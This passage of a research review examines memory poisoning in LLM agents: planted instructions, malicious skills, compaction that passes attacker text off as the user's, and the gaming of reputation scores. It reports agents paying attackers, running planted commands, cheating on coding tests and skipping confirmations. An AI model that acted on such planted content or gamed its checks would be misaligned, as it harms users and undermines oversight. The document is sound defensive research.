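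Letta also gained the most protection from a long benign history. With that history, it retrieved the planted content in 8% of later sessions instead of 56%, and the agent never acted on it. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to its core. When they inserted the optimised text halfway through a single-area series, the share of affected tasks fell from 46.3% to 6.7% in Letta but rose from 21.0% to 25.0% in Mem0. Like the average that never forgets, Letta thus gives early inputs an advantage over later ones. This protects users whose agents already have an honest history, but it helps attackers who reach an agent while it is new.

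### Persistence and propagation

Planted content can reach a later session in two ways. Yang and colleagues call it persistence when the agent retrieves an entry created when the content was first stored, and propagation when it retrieves an entry that a later session created or rewrote to include the planted content. For example, an agent might retrieve the false instruction about invoices, forward an invoice, and store a record of having done so. The memory now contains both the instruction and an apparent precedent for following it.

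With plain text, agents retrieved at least one such later entry in 18% to 40% of the sessions where they retrieved planted content, depending on the memory system. With optimised text, the range was 37% to 63%. Deleting the original entry would therefore often leave copies behind. In most of these sessions, the agent also retrieved the original. Yang and colleagues suspect that several entries together make the instruction look like an established requirement, but they did not test this separately. Optimised text produced more copies and made agents more likely to act, but the better wording could explain both.

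MemoryDojo may understate how much propagation would happen in practice, because it leaves retrieved memories out of the record it saves after each session. Software that saves the whole context could copy the instruction into memory again even when the agent ignores it.

Dash and colleagues describe a similar risk with skills. HERMES revises its skills as it uses them and treats any step that ran without an error as validated, so a planted step could become more entrenched with every run. HERMES acquired the planted skill in 58% of their cases, and 62% of those skills affected the next session. Their benchmark has only one follow-up session, so it cannot show whether the skill becomes more entrenched over time.

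### Attempts outside the laboratory

Companies are already trying to plant memories in other people's assistants. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that a 60-day review of links in email traffic had found 50 distinct prompts written for this purpose. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Many were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing instructions to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to store. Every case involved a legitimate business, and free tools let any website add such a button.

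The three benchmarks deliver the planted text in documents or tool results, so none covers this route, where the request arrives in the user's own input field. An assistant that ignores instructions in documents might still follow such a request.

Content planted in an agent's memory could also last a long time, since Bedrock lets developers keep that memory for up to 365 days, according to Unit 42. Microsoft adds that an assistant that has learned to trust a site may also trust the comments strangers post there.

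We know much less about actual harm. The Gemini and Bedrock cases are demonstrations in which researchers played both attacker and victim, although Dash and colleagues list them, along with Microsoft's findings, as real-world incidents. The companies in Microsoft's report targeted real users, but the success of their prompts varied by assistant and over time. Microsoft could no longer reproduce some behaviours reported earlier. Its examples of damage, such as a finance chief who commits millions to a promoted cloud provider, are hypothetical. Microsoft does not say how many people clicked the links, how many assistants stored the claims or how many later recommendations changed.

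## Do many small, ordinary-looking memories add up to a changed agent?

An attacker can shift a score gradually because the software adds up the inputs. With a text memory, a language model instead reads a few stored entries to decide what to do, so ten mild entries may or may not outweigh one strong one.

Researchers have rarely tested this directly. The closest experiments change the proportion of biased memories, or which experiences an agent learns from and their order. Others let an agent's memory grow without an attacker.

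### The proportion of biased memories

Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, stored slightly biased answers and measured how much they changed an agent that read them later. One agent wrote four candidate answers to each of 20 open-ended questions, and Liu stored the one that an automatic grader scored highest. One biased grader favoured longer answers, and another favoured phrases that signal authority, such as "studies show". A second agent then worked with five of the stored answers in its input.

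The individual memories looked normal. With the grader that favoured length, the stored answers averaged 298 words, compared with 290 under an unbiased grader.

Liu's measure, Γ, is the smallest average change that would turn the second agent's scores with clean memory into its scores with biased memory (the Wasserstein distance). Zero means the bias had no effect. Liu describes the unbiased scores as lying between 0 and 1 but reports distances of up to 23, so the unit is unclear and the numbers are useful only for comparing conditions.

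The table shows what happened when Liu mixed biased and clean memories in different proportions. The second column comes from the length experiment.

| Biased share of the memory | Biased share of what the agent retrieved | Γ, length bias | Γ, authority bias (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 40% | 50% | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 77% | 6.1 | 11.2 |
| 80% | 80% | 7.9 | 23.0 |
| 100% | 100% | 9.7 | 16.8 |

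The effect on length already appears at 20% and grows fairly steadily from there. The authority figures peak at 80% and drop at 100%, but they come from a single run, and 15 controlled runs afterwards found no authority effect. Liu suggests that the drop may occur because the model corrects itself when all its memories share the same bias, but does not count the authority effect as a finding. There is therefore no reason to look for a peak at 80% in other agents.

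The length result has limits too. Fully biased memory gave a Γ of 9.7 in this series but 13.18 and 6.82 in Liu's other two experiments, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. The effect appeared only in DeepSeek V4-Chat, the oldest of the three models tested, and not in DeepSeek V4-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Liu ran Claude only once.

If the pattern holds for some agents, the attacker's share of the memory matters more than the number of planted entries, as in a running average. An attacker would need 250 planted entries to reach 20% of a store with 1,000 honest ones. But an agent reads only the entries that match its current task. If there are ten honest entries about a supplier, three planted ones would make up 23% of what the agent could retrieve about it.

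### True memories, badly chosen

An attacker may be able to mislead an agent using only true memories. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this can happen when someone else controls which true experiences the agent learns from, or in what order.

One of their scenarios concerns a support agent that handles duplicate tickets. It should merge two tickets only when the account and order numbers match. Merging unverified tickets occasionally turns out well by chance. A record of that success is accurate, but an agent that learns mainly from such records may start merging tickets it shouldn't.

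In the selection tests, the agent learns from four records out of a pool of about nine, all of them true, and the attack changes which four it learns from. In the order tests, the agent reads about six records one at a time, half supporting each of two actions, and revises a short written policy after each record. The attack puts the records that favour the wrong action last. Pan and colleagues count only questions that the agent answers correctly both with no memory and with properly formed memory. On multiple-choice questions, the selection attack produced the attacker's answer in 52% to 84% of these cases, depending on the model, and the order attack did so in 37% to 95%.

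For two of the six models, the researchers also compared these attacks with more neutral conditions. The table shows how often each model still gave the right answer.

| What the agent learned from | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The full pool of records | 96.2% | 93.7% |
| The attacker's selection of four | 28.8% | 47.6% |
| All six records, in random order | 77.5% | 83.5% |
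| All six records, in the attacker's order | 42.1% | 62.4% |

The full pool gives the agent evidence that is more balanced but also more plentiful, so comparing the first two rows does not isolate the effect of selection. The comparison still shows that the harm came from the missing records, because the full pool also contained the misleading ones.

The effect of order depends on how the software updates the memory. With DeepSeek, the attack succeeded in 53.7% of cases when the model merged records one at a time, and in 99.3% when it was also told to favour recent records. When the model read all six records together, the attack never succeeded. Claude's rates in the same three conditions were 33.5%, 58.0% and 1.7%. In a memory that stores each record separately and retrieves the relevant ones, order made no difference in any of 209 cases. The order attack therefore threatens agents that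 keep a single running conclusion. The test instructions probably make the attack stronger, because they tell the model to maintain one preference. An agent that could record that the evidence was mixed might resist it better.

When each record looks ordinary, filters that check one record at a time have little to detect. With DeepSeek, a keyword filter did not reduce the average success rate across the benchmark's five kinds of attack, and a language model that judged each record reduced it only from 58.8% to 57.5%.

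It is less clear how an outsider would gain this kind of control. Pan and colleagues show that if a memory keeps only the most recent successes, controlling when tasks finish can be enough to determine which records survive. But their demonstration assumes complete control over timing, which few outsiders have, and no other events arriving in between. The histories are also tiny, and an agent with hundreds of records might be much harder to mislead.

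### Opinions in a comment thread

Seo, Choi and colleagues (2027), in *MEMORY Wins All*, tested an attack that uses ordinary opinions. Their agent runs on OpenClaw and summarises popular social media threads for its user every day. The attacker posts comments that respond to the thread and then drift to an opinion about a brand, a politician or a policy. The comments contain no instructions, and a filter that looks for instructions flagged only 7 of 7,000.

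The attack also requires the user to install the attacker's summarising skill, an add-on from a public marketplace. The skill summarises the whole thread, as advertised, but saves only the attacker's comments to memory. It recognises them by a hidden statistical pattern in their choice of synonyms. It also has the agent add a heading to each saved comment, listing the topic's names and the decisions the opinion might affect, so that the agent will consult it later.

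Seo and colleagues asked the agent for product recommendations and for its opinion on rumours, policies and election candidates. With the skill installed, each of six lightweight models gave answers matching the attacker's position at least 96% of the time on average, compared with 11% to 27% without the attack. On GPT-5.5, the figure rose from 42% to 91%.

Most of the attack's effect came from the skill. When the researchers removed both its selection rule and its headings, DeepSeek-V4-Flash sided with the attacker in only 3% to 22% of answers, depending on the category. In three of the four categories, that was lower than with no attack. Honest comments outnumbered the planted ones, and the summary reflected this. Restoring the selection rule alone raised the rate to 83% to 85% in three categories, but only to 14% for celebrity rumours.

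The attack is therefore closer to installing a malicious program than to gradual persuasion. It is still realistic, since a careful user could easily install the skill, which passed eight security scanners and the automated audit of ClawHub, OpenClaw's official marketplace. But the 96% figure is weak evidence of how well an attacker who can only post comments would do.

A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to that case. Seo and colleagues collected 120 real Reddit threads, with no planted comments, and had an agent summarise each one into memory before answering a question on its topic. With an empty memory, 45.0% of answers leaned towards the position being measured. This rose to 55.0% when the agent summarised all the comments, and to 73.3% when it summarised only those on one side. The first increase is about 12 answers out of 120, so part of it may be chance. Ordinary opinions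 still seem to have some influence through memory, and much more when the opposing ones are left out. This fits the selection results in MemForm.

The model's existing knowledge limits the effect. When Seo and colleagues stored comments endorsing 200 well-known conspiracy claims about historical events, the agent agreed with only 28% of the claims. When they replaced the famous names with invented ones, it agreed with 63%. Planted opinions work best on questions where the model has no firm view. An agent that can check an authoritative record, such as a bank ledger, presumably has similar protection against false facts.

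Seo and colleagues also propose a defence in which a language model examines every new or changed memory record and removes those with a biased opinion that could sway the user's decisions. The model caught 82.1% of the planted records and wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless ones. Detection was much better for election candidates (98.4%) than for advertising (69.3%) or politics (63.0%). If an attacker planted ten comments on a political issue, nearly four would survive on average.

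The false-alarm rate comes from 1,000 neutral comments, so it does not show how often the filter would delete an opinion the user wants the agent to remember, such as a colleague's warning about a supplier. The filter also judges each record separately, so it cannot detect that forty mild comments all favour the same brand.

### When agents copy their own past

Biased memories can come from the agent itself as well as from outside. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong et al., 2025) describes "experience-following", an agent's tendency to produce output similar to a stored output when the new task resembles the stored one. If the stored output was wrong, the agent may repeat the mistake and store it again.

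Xiong and colleagues tested agents for health records, driving and network security. According to *Smarter Memories, Stronger Agents*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the work, adding every experience to memory gave worse results than adding none. Adding only good experiences and deleting unhelpful ones improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points over the simpler policies.

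*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) turned this loop into an attack. The targeted software retrieves similar past successes, shows them to the model as examples, and stores the new attempt if it also looks like a success. The attacker supplies a document containing code that, when the agent runs it, fills a memory store with records of "successes", some honest and some unsafe, such as skipping validation checks. The attacker worded the unsafe records to resemble common requests, so a small number of them made up a large fraction of what the agent retrieved for ordinary tasks. The attack plants its records in bulk and only works on an agent that runs code it finds in documents, but it shows that an attacker's share of what an agent retrieves can be much larger than their share of the store.

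Whether the loop makes a small bias grow depends on how the agent uses what it retrieves. Suppose it retrieves five records at random from a store in which 20% are bad. If it copies one of the five at random, 20% of its new records will be bad on average, and the bad share stays roughly constant, whatever share it starts from. If it follows the majority of the five instead, only about 6% of its new records will be bad, and the share shrinks. But once more than half the store is bad, the majority rule makes the share grow towards 100%. At 60%, for example, 68% of the new records will be bad.

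Liu's length results look more like random copying than the majority rule. With biased shares of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the effect was 12%, 39%, 63% and 81% of its full size. Random copying would give percentages equal to the biased shares, while the majority rule would give 6%, 32%, 68% and 94%. The evidence is weak because it comes from noisy measurements of one older model, and the experiment did not feed the agent's new answers back into memory.

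### Growth without an attacker

A growing memory can also make an agent less safe when nobody is trying to influence it. This effect is hard to measure because the agent's work also changes over time. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on a mailbox from Enron, an energy company then close to collapse. The agent's safety violations accumulated over the months, but so did those of an agent with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

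To separate the two effects, they saved copies of the memory after different numbers of interactions and tested the agent on the same requests with each copy. They counted a violation only if the same model without memory gave a safe answer and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored memory. For example, an assistant in a medical practice might answer one diabetic patient with details from another's records. Across eight memory designs, agents with memory did worse than the agent without it, and the violation rate tended to rise as memory grew.

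Shuffling the order of the interactions left the effect mostly in place, so it came from what the memory contained. This differs from the order effect in MemForm, where the agent condensed its records into one policy as it went along. It also differs from a slow push, because the entries do not all move the agent in one direction. As a memory grows, more of its entries can match a request they don't suit.

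*The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a shift in a more specific direction, in which an agent applies a reasonable request beyond the situation it was meant for. After a user asked an agent to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, the agent acted on high-stakes tasks without checking first. After a user asked for kindness, the agent endorsed incorrect work. MemForm reports a similar result with a history of about six true records. DeepSeek answered correctly in 99.4% of cases like those in the records, but in only 26.7% of cases outside them.

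Better models may not solve this. Liu found no length effect in newer models, but *The Memory Trap* reports that stronger Claude models cheated more when they had memory. The test was ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The two studies measure very different things, since copying the length of an old answer is a much simpler habit than reusing an old shortcut.

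Some of the change may come from the amount of text in the model's input. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) lengthened the input of several agents without using stored memory, and measured how often they refused harmful requests. At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate had risen from about 5% to 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's had fallen from about 80% to 10%. An experiment that adds more and more planted memories therefore needs a comparison with the same amount of harmless text, to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of length.

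### How much do honest memories dilute an attack?

The best measurements of dilution come from an attack that plants one strong entry. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) refined a planted text on their own copies of various agents, then tested it in memories with 100 to 3,000 honest entries. The agent retrieved five entries for each request. In the setting with the largest drop, it retrieved the planted entry 99% of the time with 100 honest entries and 77% of the time with 3,000. At that larger size, the attack still succeeded from start to finish in 59% to 69% of cases.

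This is far less dilution than averaging would produce, because the agent retrieves only the five best matches, and a well-written entry is usually among them however many unrelated notes surround it. If the agent instead averaged over its whole memory, making the store 30 times larger would cut the weight of one entry to about a thirtieth.

Legitimate content diluted the attack more when it arrived alongside the planted text. When the tool that delivered the text returned ten items instead of one, the rate at which the agent stored the attacker's message fell from 75–83% to 52–61%, and the attack's overall success rate fell from 71–76% to 47–52%. Reading several sources before writing a note may therefore protect an agent more than having a long history.

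In MemoryDojo, where the planted text was plain, a history of honest conversations weakened the attack in all five memory systems. This dilution could have a larger effect on a slow push, which relies on weaker entries that may be easier to crowd out, but Zang and colleagues did not test that.

### Has anyone shown saturation in a text memory?

To show saturation, an experiment has to build up a bias and then present the agent with contrary evidence. The closest to this is a further test in MemForm, in which Pan and colleagues fixed the last of the six records and shuffled the other five. The agent chose the attacker's action in 65.8% of cases when the last record supported that action, and in 9.4% when the last record supported the right one.

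One honest record at the end was therefore usually enough to bring the agent back. A memory that follows its latest input this closely hardly accumulates anything, which is the opposite of windup. The earlier records still had some influence, because reshuffling them changed the outcome for 30% of questions even when the last record was honest. But these histories always contained three honest records and three misleading ones, so the results don't show what happens when misleading records outnumber honest ones by, say, a hundred to three.

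In another example, old memory overrode new evidence. One of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' agents had an address in memory and used its old postcode, even though the email thread it was answering contained a correction. This meets the definition of saturation in a narrow sense, but a single stored fact was enough, so it involved no build-up.

Present evidence suggests that biased memories can affect an agent in proportion to their share of its memory, at least in one older model, and that honest memories only weakly dilute the effect of a planted one. Nobody has found a threshold beyond which text memories suddenly change an agent's behavior, or shown that a gradual build-up makes the agent stop responding to correction.

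None of these studies varied the number of weak planted entries from a few to hundreds while keeping the honest history the same, and none stopped the attack to measure how long the agent took to recover. Lin and colleagues propose a design that would suit such a test, in which researchers hold the earlier history and the task fixed, make one change, and trace its effect on what the agent retrieves and does. The agent would also have to store its own results as it worked, because a small bias could grow through those results without further input from the attacker.

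## What happens to planted content when an agent summarises its own history?

Unlike most of the memories discussed so far, a session summary is rewritten by the agent whenever the context window fills up, so planted text can change long after the attacker delivered it. Rewriting might gradually remove a false claim, but it might also remove the details that gave the agent reason to doubt the claim. Nearly all the attack experiments on summaries plant a single item, so they are weak evidence about attacks that push memory gradually towards an extreme.

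### How compaction works

Tirmazi and colleagues use OpenAI's coding agent Codex as their main example. When the history passes a token limit set somewhat below the size of the context window, Codex sends all of it to the model with a fixed prompt asking for a summary. The system prompt stays intact because Codex adds it again to every call. Anthropic's Claude Code tries steps that need less computation, such as shortening large tool outputs, before it asks for a summary.

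The summary goes back to the model as a message in a conversation, where each message has a role, such as user, assistant or tool. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and in every one the software inserted the summary as a user message. Text that the model wrote, partly from web pages and emails, therefore has the role normally given to the user's own words.

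Tirmazi and colleagues conclude that each further compaction "can only discard more information", since each new summary builds on the last. Their proofs cover a single compaction, and they leave repeated compaction as an open problem. The conclusion is true of information about the original history. If the first summary leaves out who suggested a payment, the second can't restore it unless the agent looks it up in a file or the stored transcript. But a summary can also gain false statements, since a model may write things that the history doesn't support.

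### The source and the doubt

For planted content, two kinds of detail matter most: the label showing who wrote a statement, and qualifiers such as "may" or "reportedly" that keep it weak. In this invented example, a purchasing agent reads a supplier's website and then summarises its history three times:

1. "A web page claims that Norvik Parts may be exempt from invoice checks."
2. "Norvik Parts may be exempt from invoice checks."
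3. "Norvik Parts is exempt from invoice checks."

The second summary leaves out the source of the claim, and the third also leaves out the doubt about it. Each is a plausible shortening of the one before, but an agent that reads only the third cannot tell that the claim came from the supplier.

Researchers have measured both losses in memory software, which similarly rewrites conversations into stored entries. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 350 pairs of histories. In each pair, one history had the user state a claim, and the other had the same claim come from a source that could not speak for the user, such as a third-party report. In 48 of the 49 combinations of memory-writing prompt and model they tested, at least one claim ended up with more authority than its source justified. For example, a stranger's report that the user lives in Seattle became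 a fact about the user.

That count shows only that the fault is widespread. On average, the software kept 26% of the claims from these weaker sources, and about two thirds of the kept claims gained authority they shouldn't have had.

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) found that two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, dropped the qualifiers from ten tentative remarks about a user's promotion and turned each into a confident statement that the user had administrator clearance. A store that kept the original wording did this to none of them. Kwon then gave different wordings of the claim directly to five models deciding on access requests. When the memory stated the clearance flatly, the models wrongly granted 81% of requests, which was every request the false clearance would have covered. With "probably" added, the rate fell to between 0% and 40%. Attributing the flat statement to a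 user made almost no difference for four of the five models.

In that test, losing the qualifier did more damage than losing the source. But keeping qualifiers does not protect against an attacker who writes a confident lie, because it has no qualifier to keep.

### Drift without an attacker

Ordinary summarising might also distort a memory over time. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* gives the example of a user who says "I like mild spicy food". The memory becomes "likes spicy food" and then "loves very spicy food", until the agent suggests ghost pepper wings. Like the Norvik example, this is an illustration, not a measurement.

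The same paper derives a limit on drift. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, then T rewrites add at most Tε. If the software corrects the memory against an unaltered log every N rewrites, the error stays below about Nε, plus whatever the correction leaves behind. With a correction every 10 rewrites, a memory rewritten 100 times could be off by about 10ε instead of 100ε. The result follows from the assumptions that each error is small and that the correction works. The paper proposes experiments to test whether real agents behave this way but doesn't run them.

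Others have mostly measured how much information is lost. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a model kept 91% of a project's constraints after one compaction, 62% after two and 46% after three. The lost constraints included a client's veto on a particular database and a server location chosen to comply with privacy law. The model used its defaults instead, and its output showed no uncertainty about the gaps.

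Summaries sometimes lose information for reasons that have little to do with its content. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tracks one line about a user's favourite skincare brand in a summary that the model kept rewriting. After 8 sessions, the line was 136 words into a 340-word summary. After 30, it was 1,164 words into a 1,255-word summary. The software then began cutting the ends off overlong summaries, and by session 35 the line was gone. A warning about a supplier could disappear in the same way.

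Models also add rules that nobody gave them. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, ran small open models on tasks with a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do, then compared their summaries with the ledger. Depending on the model, at least 1.2% to 2.4% of summaries contained a restriction that the ledger didn't support, and at least 0.1% to 1.3% contained an unsupported approval. In one case, a colleague had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary still listed the approval.

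The false approvals were rare but may have contributed to unauthorised actions. When Chu replaced the approvals with neutral filler, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. A later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs.

### Why planted data did better than planted instructions

Fei and colleagues studied what happens when security software relies on a summary. They used Progent, a program that reads the user's request and writes a policy listing what the agent may do. The policy normally protects against planted instructions because the attacker's text isn't in the request. Progent's own integrations write one policy per session, but agents completed few later tasks under a fixed policy, so Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new one for each request.

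In the paper's main example, a user asks a banking agent about last month's spending. One of the transactions contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user never asked for one. When the agent later summarises its history, it lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's latest request and writes a policy that permits a payment to the attacker.

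Claude Code handled planted instructions better than this. In 19 of 20 live sessions, its summary kept the attacker's account number but described it as part of an instruction the agent had declined. The policies based on these summaries left the account out, so content can survive compaction without gaining influence.

Planted account numbers ended up in later policies much more often when they were written as plain data. In one experiment, the user asked what a document said and, after a compaction, asked the agent to make the change it described. Progent's new policy named the attacker's account in 55 of 80 cases when the document presented it as data, and in 9 of 79 when the document contained an injected instruction. These are counts of policies, not of summaries that kept the account. When Progent worked from the user's own two messages, its policy never named the account.

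The difference arises because a command addressed to an AI agent looks out of place in a bank record, so a summarising model can flag it. A landlord's notice with a new account number looks the same whether the landlord or an attacker wrote it. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that sees only the text:

P(accept genuine) − P(accept forged) ≤ TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures how well anyone could tell the text of genuine notices from that of forged ones. It is 0 if they can't be told apart and 1 if they always can. If TV is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of genuine notices, it must accept at least 85% of forged ones. A better summarising prompt can't change this limit, but checking who sent the notice can.

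Even a clear statement from the user gave little protection once it had been summarised. In another test, the user gave the agent the landlord's real account number, and the agent then read a notice with the attacker's number instead. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies written from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%) when one model wrote them, and in 59% when a newer model did. Policies based on the user's own words never allowed it. An agent acting under the summary-based policies paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

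### Text that passes for the user's

In Fei and colleagues' tests, the planted text lost its source after the model had read it. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) found that some coding agents remove the source earlier. Before asking for a summary, they turn the conversation into one string and mark each speaker with an ordinary text label. A document that imitates the user's label can then pass for something the user typed. Other agents send the summarising model separate messages, each with its role in a field that a document can't alter.

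Dabirsiaghi planted the same false approval in the histories of nine agents, using each agent's own summarising prompt and three models. In the five agents that flattened the conversation, the summary attributed the approval to the user in 87% to 100% of runs. This never happened in the four agents that kept the roles separate, or in any agent without the planted text. In a separate test on one of the flattening agents, the summary attributed the same words to the user in 87% of runs when they carried a label imitating the user's, and in 6% when they did not.

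Codex is one of the four agents that resisted this attack, but Fei and colleagues found that it places the finished summary in a user message. These results are compatible because separate roles help the summarising model identify who wrote each message, but don't control how the software labels the summary afterwards.

Dabirsiaghi also compacted the same histories five times in a row. In the flattening agent tested, 72% of summaries contained the false claim after both the first and fifth rounds, and the share attributing it to the user stayed at 67%. The outcome therefore depended on the first compaction.

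The project constraints in *Facts as First Class Objects* fared much worse over three rounds. The two experiments used different tasks and prompts, so the comparison is loose, but it raises the possibility that an agent keeps a planted approval and loses the rules that limit it, which would give the approval more influence.

The agent acted on the false approval and ran the attacker's command in all five runs with a short history, but in only two of five with a history of about 263,000 tokens. At each length, a genuine approval from the user gave the same result as the false one, so the longer history made the agent more cautious in general, not better at spotting the forgery. In a live test of one complete product, the attack worked in three of six sessions, but the agent never ran the command after compaction in matched sessions without the planted line.

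Dabirsiaghi ran a test that is relevant to slow pushes. With four copies of the line planted in a long history, the agent obeyed in none of five runs, compared with two of five for a single copy. Dabirsiaghi suggests that the summarising model treated the copies as boilerplate and compressed them. There were very few runs, and an attacker who reworded the line each time might do better.

### Remedies for summaries

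The simplest remedy is to reload the user's original instructions after each compaction instead of relying on the summary. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), summarising models in one set of tests kept only 17% of user constraints on average, while a separate step that extracted the constraints and pinned them in the context preserved most. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to avoid six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can often work out what it is building from its files, but a rule the user mentioned in conversation may not be recorded anywhere else.

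Reloading the rules from a saved copy doesn't remove the planted claim, so the agent may still read that a supplier is exempt from them. The agent must also be unable to edit the copy. Claude Code loads a project's instruction file as a user message in the next session, and Fei and colleagues point out that the agent can edit that file.

Fei and colleagues go further by giving the agent the summary but giving Progent, the security software, only the user's own messages, which the software authenticates on arrival and copies word for word. In 40 attacked runs, no attacker action succeeded while the agent was reading the summary, compared with seven without this protection. This protection can't help when the user leaves the choice to a document, as in "pay the account in the notice", because the user's message then contains no account to check against.

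OpenAI has adopted a simpler version in Codex. Since October 2026, the component that reviews the agent's actions has treated summaries as the assistant's words. When Fei and colleagues altered a summary to contain a false request from the user, the component's earlier version approved the attacker's payment in 5 of 33 cases, and the new version approved it in none.

Summaries can also keep source labels. Zhan and colleagues told models to preserve who made each claim, any uncertainty and any endorsement by the user. Among claims that the models had to keep, this instruction cut the share that gained undue authority from 56% to 10%. In a full test, labelling each stored memory with what it could authorise reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero, with almost no change in the number of legitimate tasks completed. Such labels could also help limit how much any one source contributes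 to memory.

The way a note labels its source and certainty affects whether a model keeps that qualification when it rewrites the note. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote the same notes with this information either in separate labelled fields or in brackets after the claim. Under very tight length limits, one model kept the qualification in 30% of cases with fields and 14% with brackets, and another kept it in 56% and 41%. Making the bracketed remark longer didn't help. Even with fields, the first model lost the qualification most of the time, so it seems safer for the software to store the source outside the text that the model rewrites.

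Comparing the summary with an unaltered log can catch errors that labels miss, and most agents already keep the full transcript. Dabirsiaghi tested a program that compares each claim the summary attributes to the user with what the user typed, and removes the attribution if the claim more closely resembles untrusted text. It caught 77% of the false approvals and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate content. Requiring an exact match caught nearly all the false approvals, but because good summaries paraphrase, it also relabelled at least 72% of legitimate content. The landlord's notice would pass this check, since a summary can correctly attribute the account number to the notice.

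Another option is to rewrite less of the history. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, tested their own method, which keeps every user message and visible agent reply word for word, drops the tool outputs, and lets the agent search the full log. When they replayed one coding session 35 times with each method, the agent stuck to its earlier plan about twice as often with theirs as with an ordinary summary. They didn't test attacks. Dropping tool outputs should remove much planted text, but anything the agent had repeated in its replies would stay.

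Keeping those replies could also preserve the agent's own warnings. Before compaction in Dabirsiaghi's live sessions, the agent had inspected the attacker's script and refused to run it. The attack tended to succeed when the summary left out that refusal. In a later experiment, every history contained a detailed record of such an inspection, and the agent ran the command in only one of 40 attacked runs.

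## Can an agent build up a good reputation and then exploit it?

Labelling a stored claim with its source helps only if the agent knows how far to trust that source. The usual measure of trust is a reputation score, a number that summarises reports of past conduct. Other agents use it to decide whom to hire, whom to believe or who may write to a shared memory. A dishonest agent can raise its score through honest work and exploit it later. This attack builds up through many ordinary inputs, whereas most studies of text memory examine single planted notes.

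### Why a long good record masks bad acts

One widely used score is the beta reputation, which Jøsang and Ismail published in 2002:

score = (good reports + 1) / (all reports + 2)

The score is the estimated probability that the next interaction will go well, assuming every probability was equally likely at the start. A newcomer with no reports scores 0.5, and one good report raises that to 0.67.

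Suppose other agents will deal with anyone who scores at least 0.8. The table shows what happens when agents with good records of different lengths start to cheat.

| Good reports so far | Score | Score after 20 bad reports | Bad reports needed to fall below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 2 |
| 98 | 0.990 | 0.825 | 24 |
| 998 | 0.999 | 0.979 | 249 |

Going from 98 good reports to 998 barely changes the score, but it lets the agent cheat ten times as many times before anyone turns it away. This is windup, as in the supplier example. The score can't exceed 1, but the counts behind it have no limit, so capping the score doesn't stop the build-up.

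The formula also doesn't account for the order of reports. An agent with 800 good reports and 200 bad ones scores about 0.8 whether the bad ones were spread randomly through its history or were the latest 200. In an on-off attack, the agent cheats until its score nears the threshold, works honestly until its score is safely above it, and then cheats again. It can keep this up indefinitely, cheating in almost a fifth of its dealings.

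Raters can also attack intermittently. In *DGTEN*, Usman and Lee (2025) simulated attackers who post false complaints about a tenth of well-regarded users in one period and none in the next. This is harder to detect if the periods are too long, which blurs the switching, or too short, which leaves too few ratings to learn from. They also simulated a gradual attack, in which fake praise goes to slightly more badly rated users each period until it reaches up to 15% of them. This is one of the few gradual attacks that researchers have simulated, although the attackers were artificially added to real ratings between Bitcoin traders.

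### A rule that makes established agents hard to block

Under the trust rule from *SuperLocalMemory*, as noted earlier, it takes about 27 flagged writes to block a new agent but about 290 to block one with 1,000 earlier signals. These figures come from the published formula, not from a test. Trust has to fall from 1.0 to below 0.3, so the total loss must exceed 0.7:

0.03 × [1/(1 + 0.01n) + 1/(1 + 0.01(n + 1)) + …] > 0.7

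Here n is the number of signals before the attack. The first flagged write lowers a new agent's trust by 0.03, but it lowers the trust of an agent with 1,000 earlier signals by only 0.03/11, or about 0.003.

The figure of 290 assumes that trust never rises above 1.0, but the formula has no ceiling. If the software doesn't add one, 1,000 consistent writes would raise trust to about 3.4, and blocking the agent would then take nearly 2,000 flagged writes. A ceiling would lower that number, but blocking the agent would still take more than ten times as many flagged writes as blocking a new agent, because the count n keeps growing.

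The divisor keeps trust stable, which is useful when the signals are noisy, since a few false alarms won't block an established agent. The paper also makes bad signals larger than good ones, so that trust is harder to gain than to lose. But three consistent writes at +0.01 each still offset one flagged write at −0.03. By the formula, an agent that follows every flagged write with three consistent ones would stay within 0.05 of its starting trust indefinitely.

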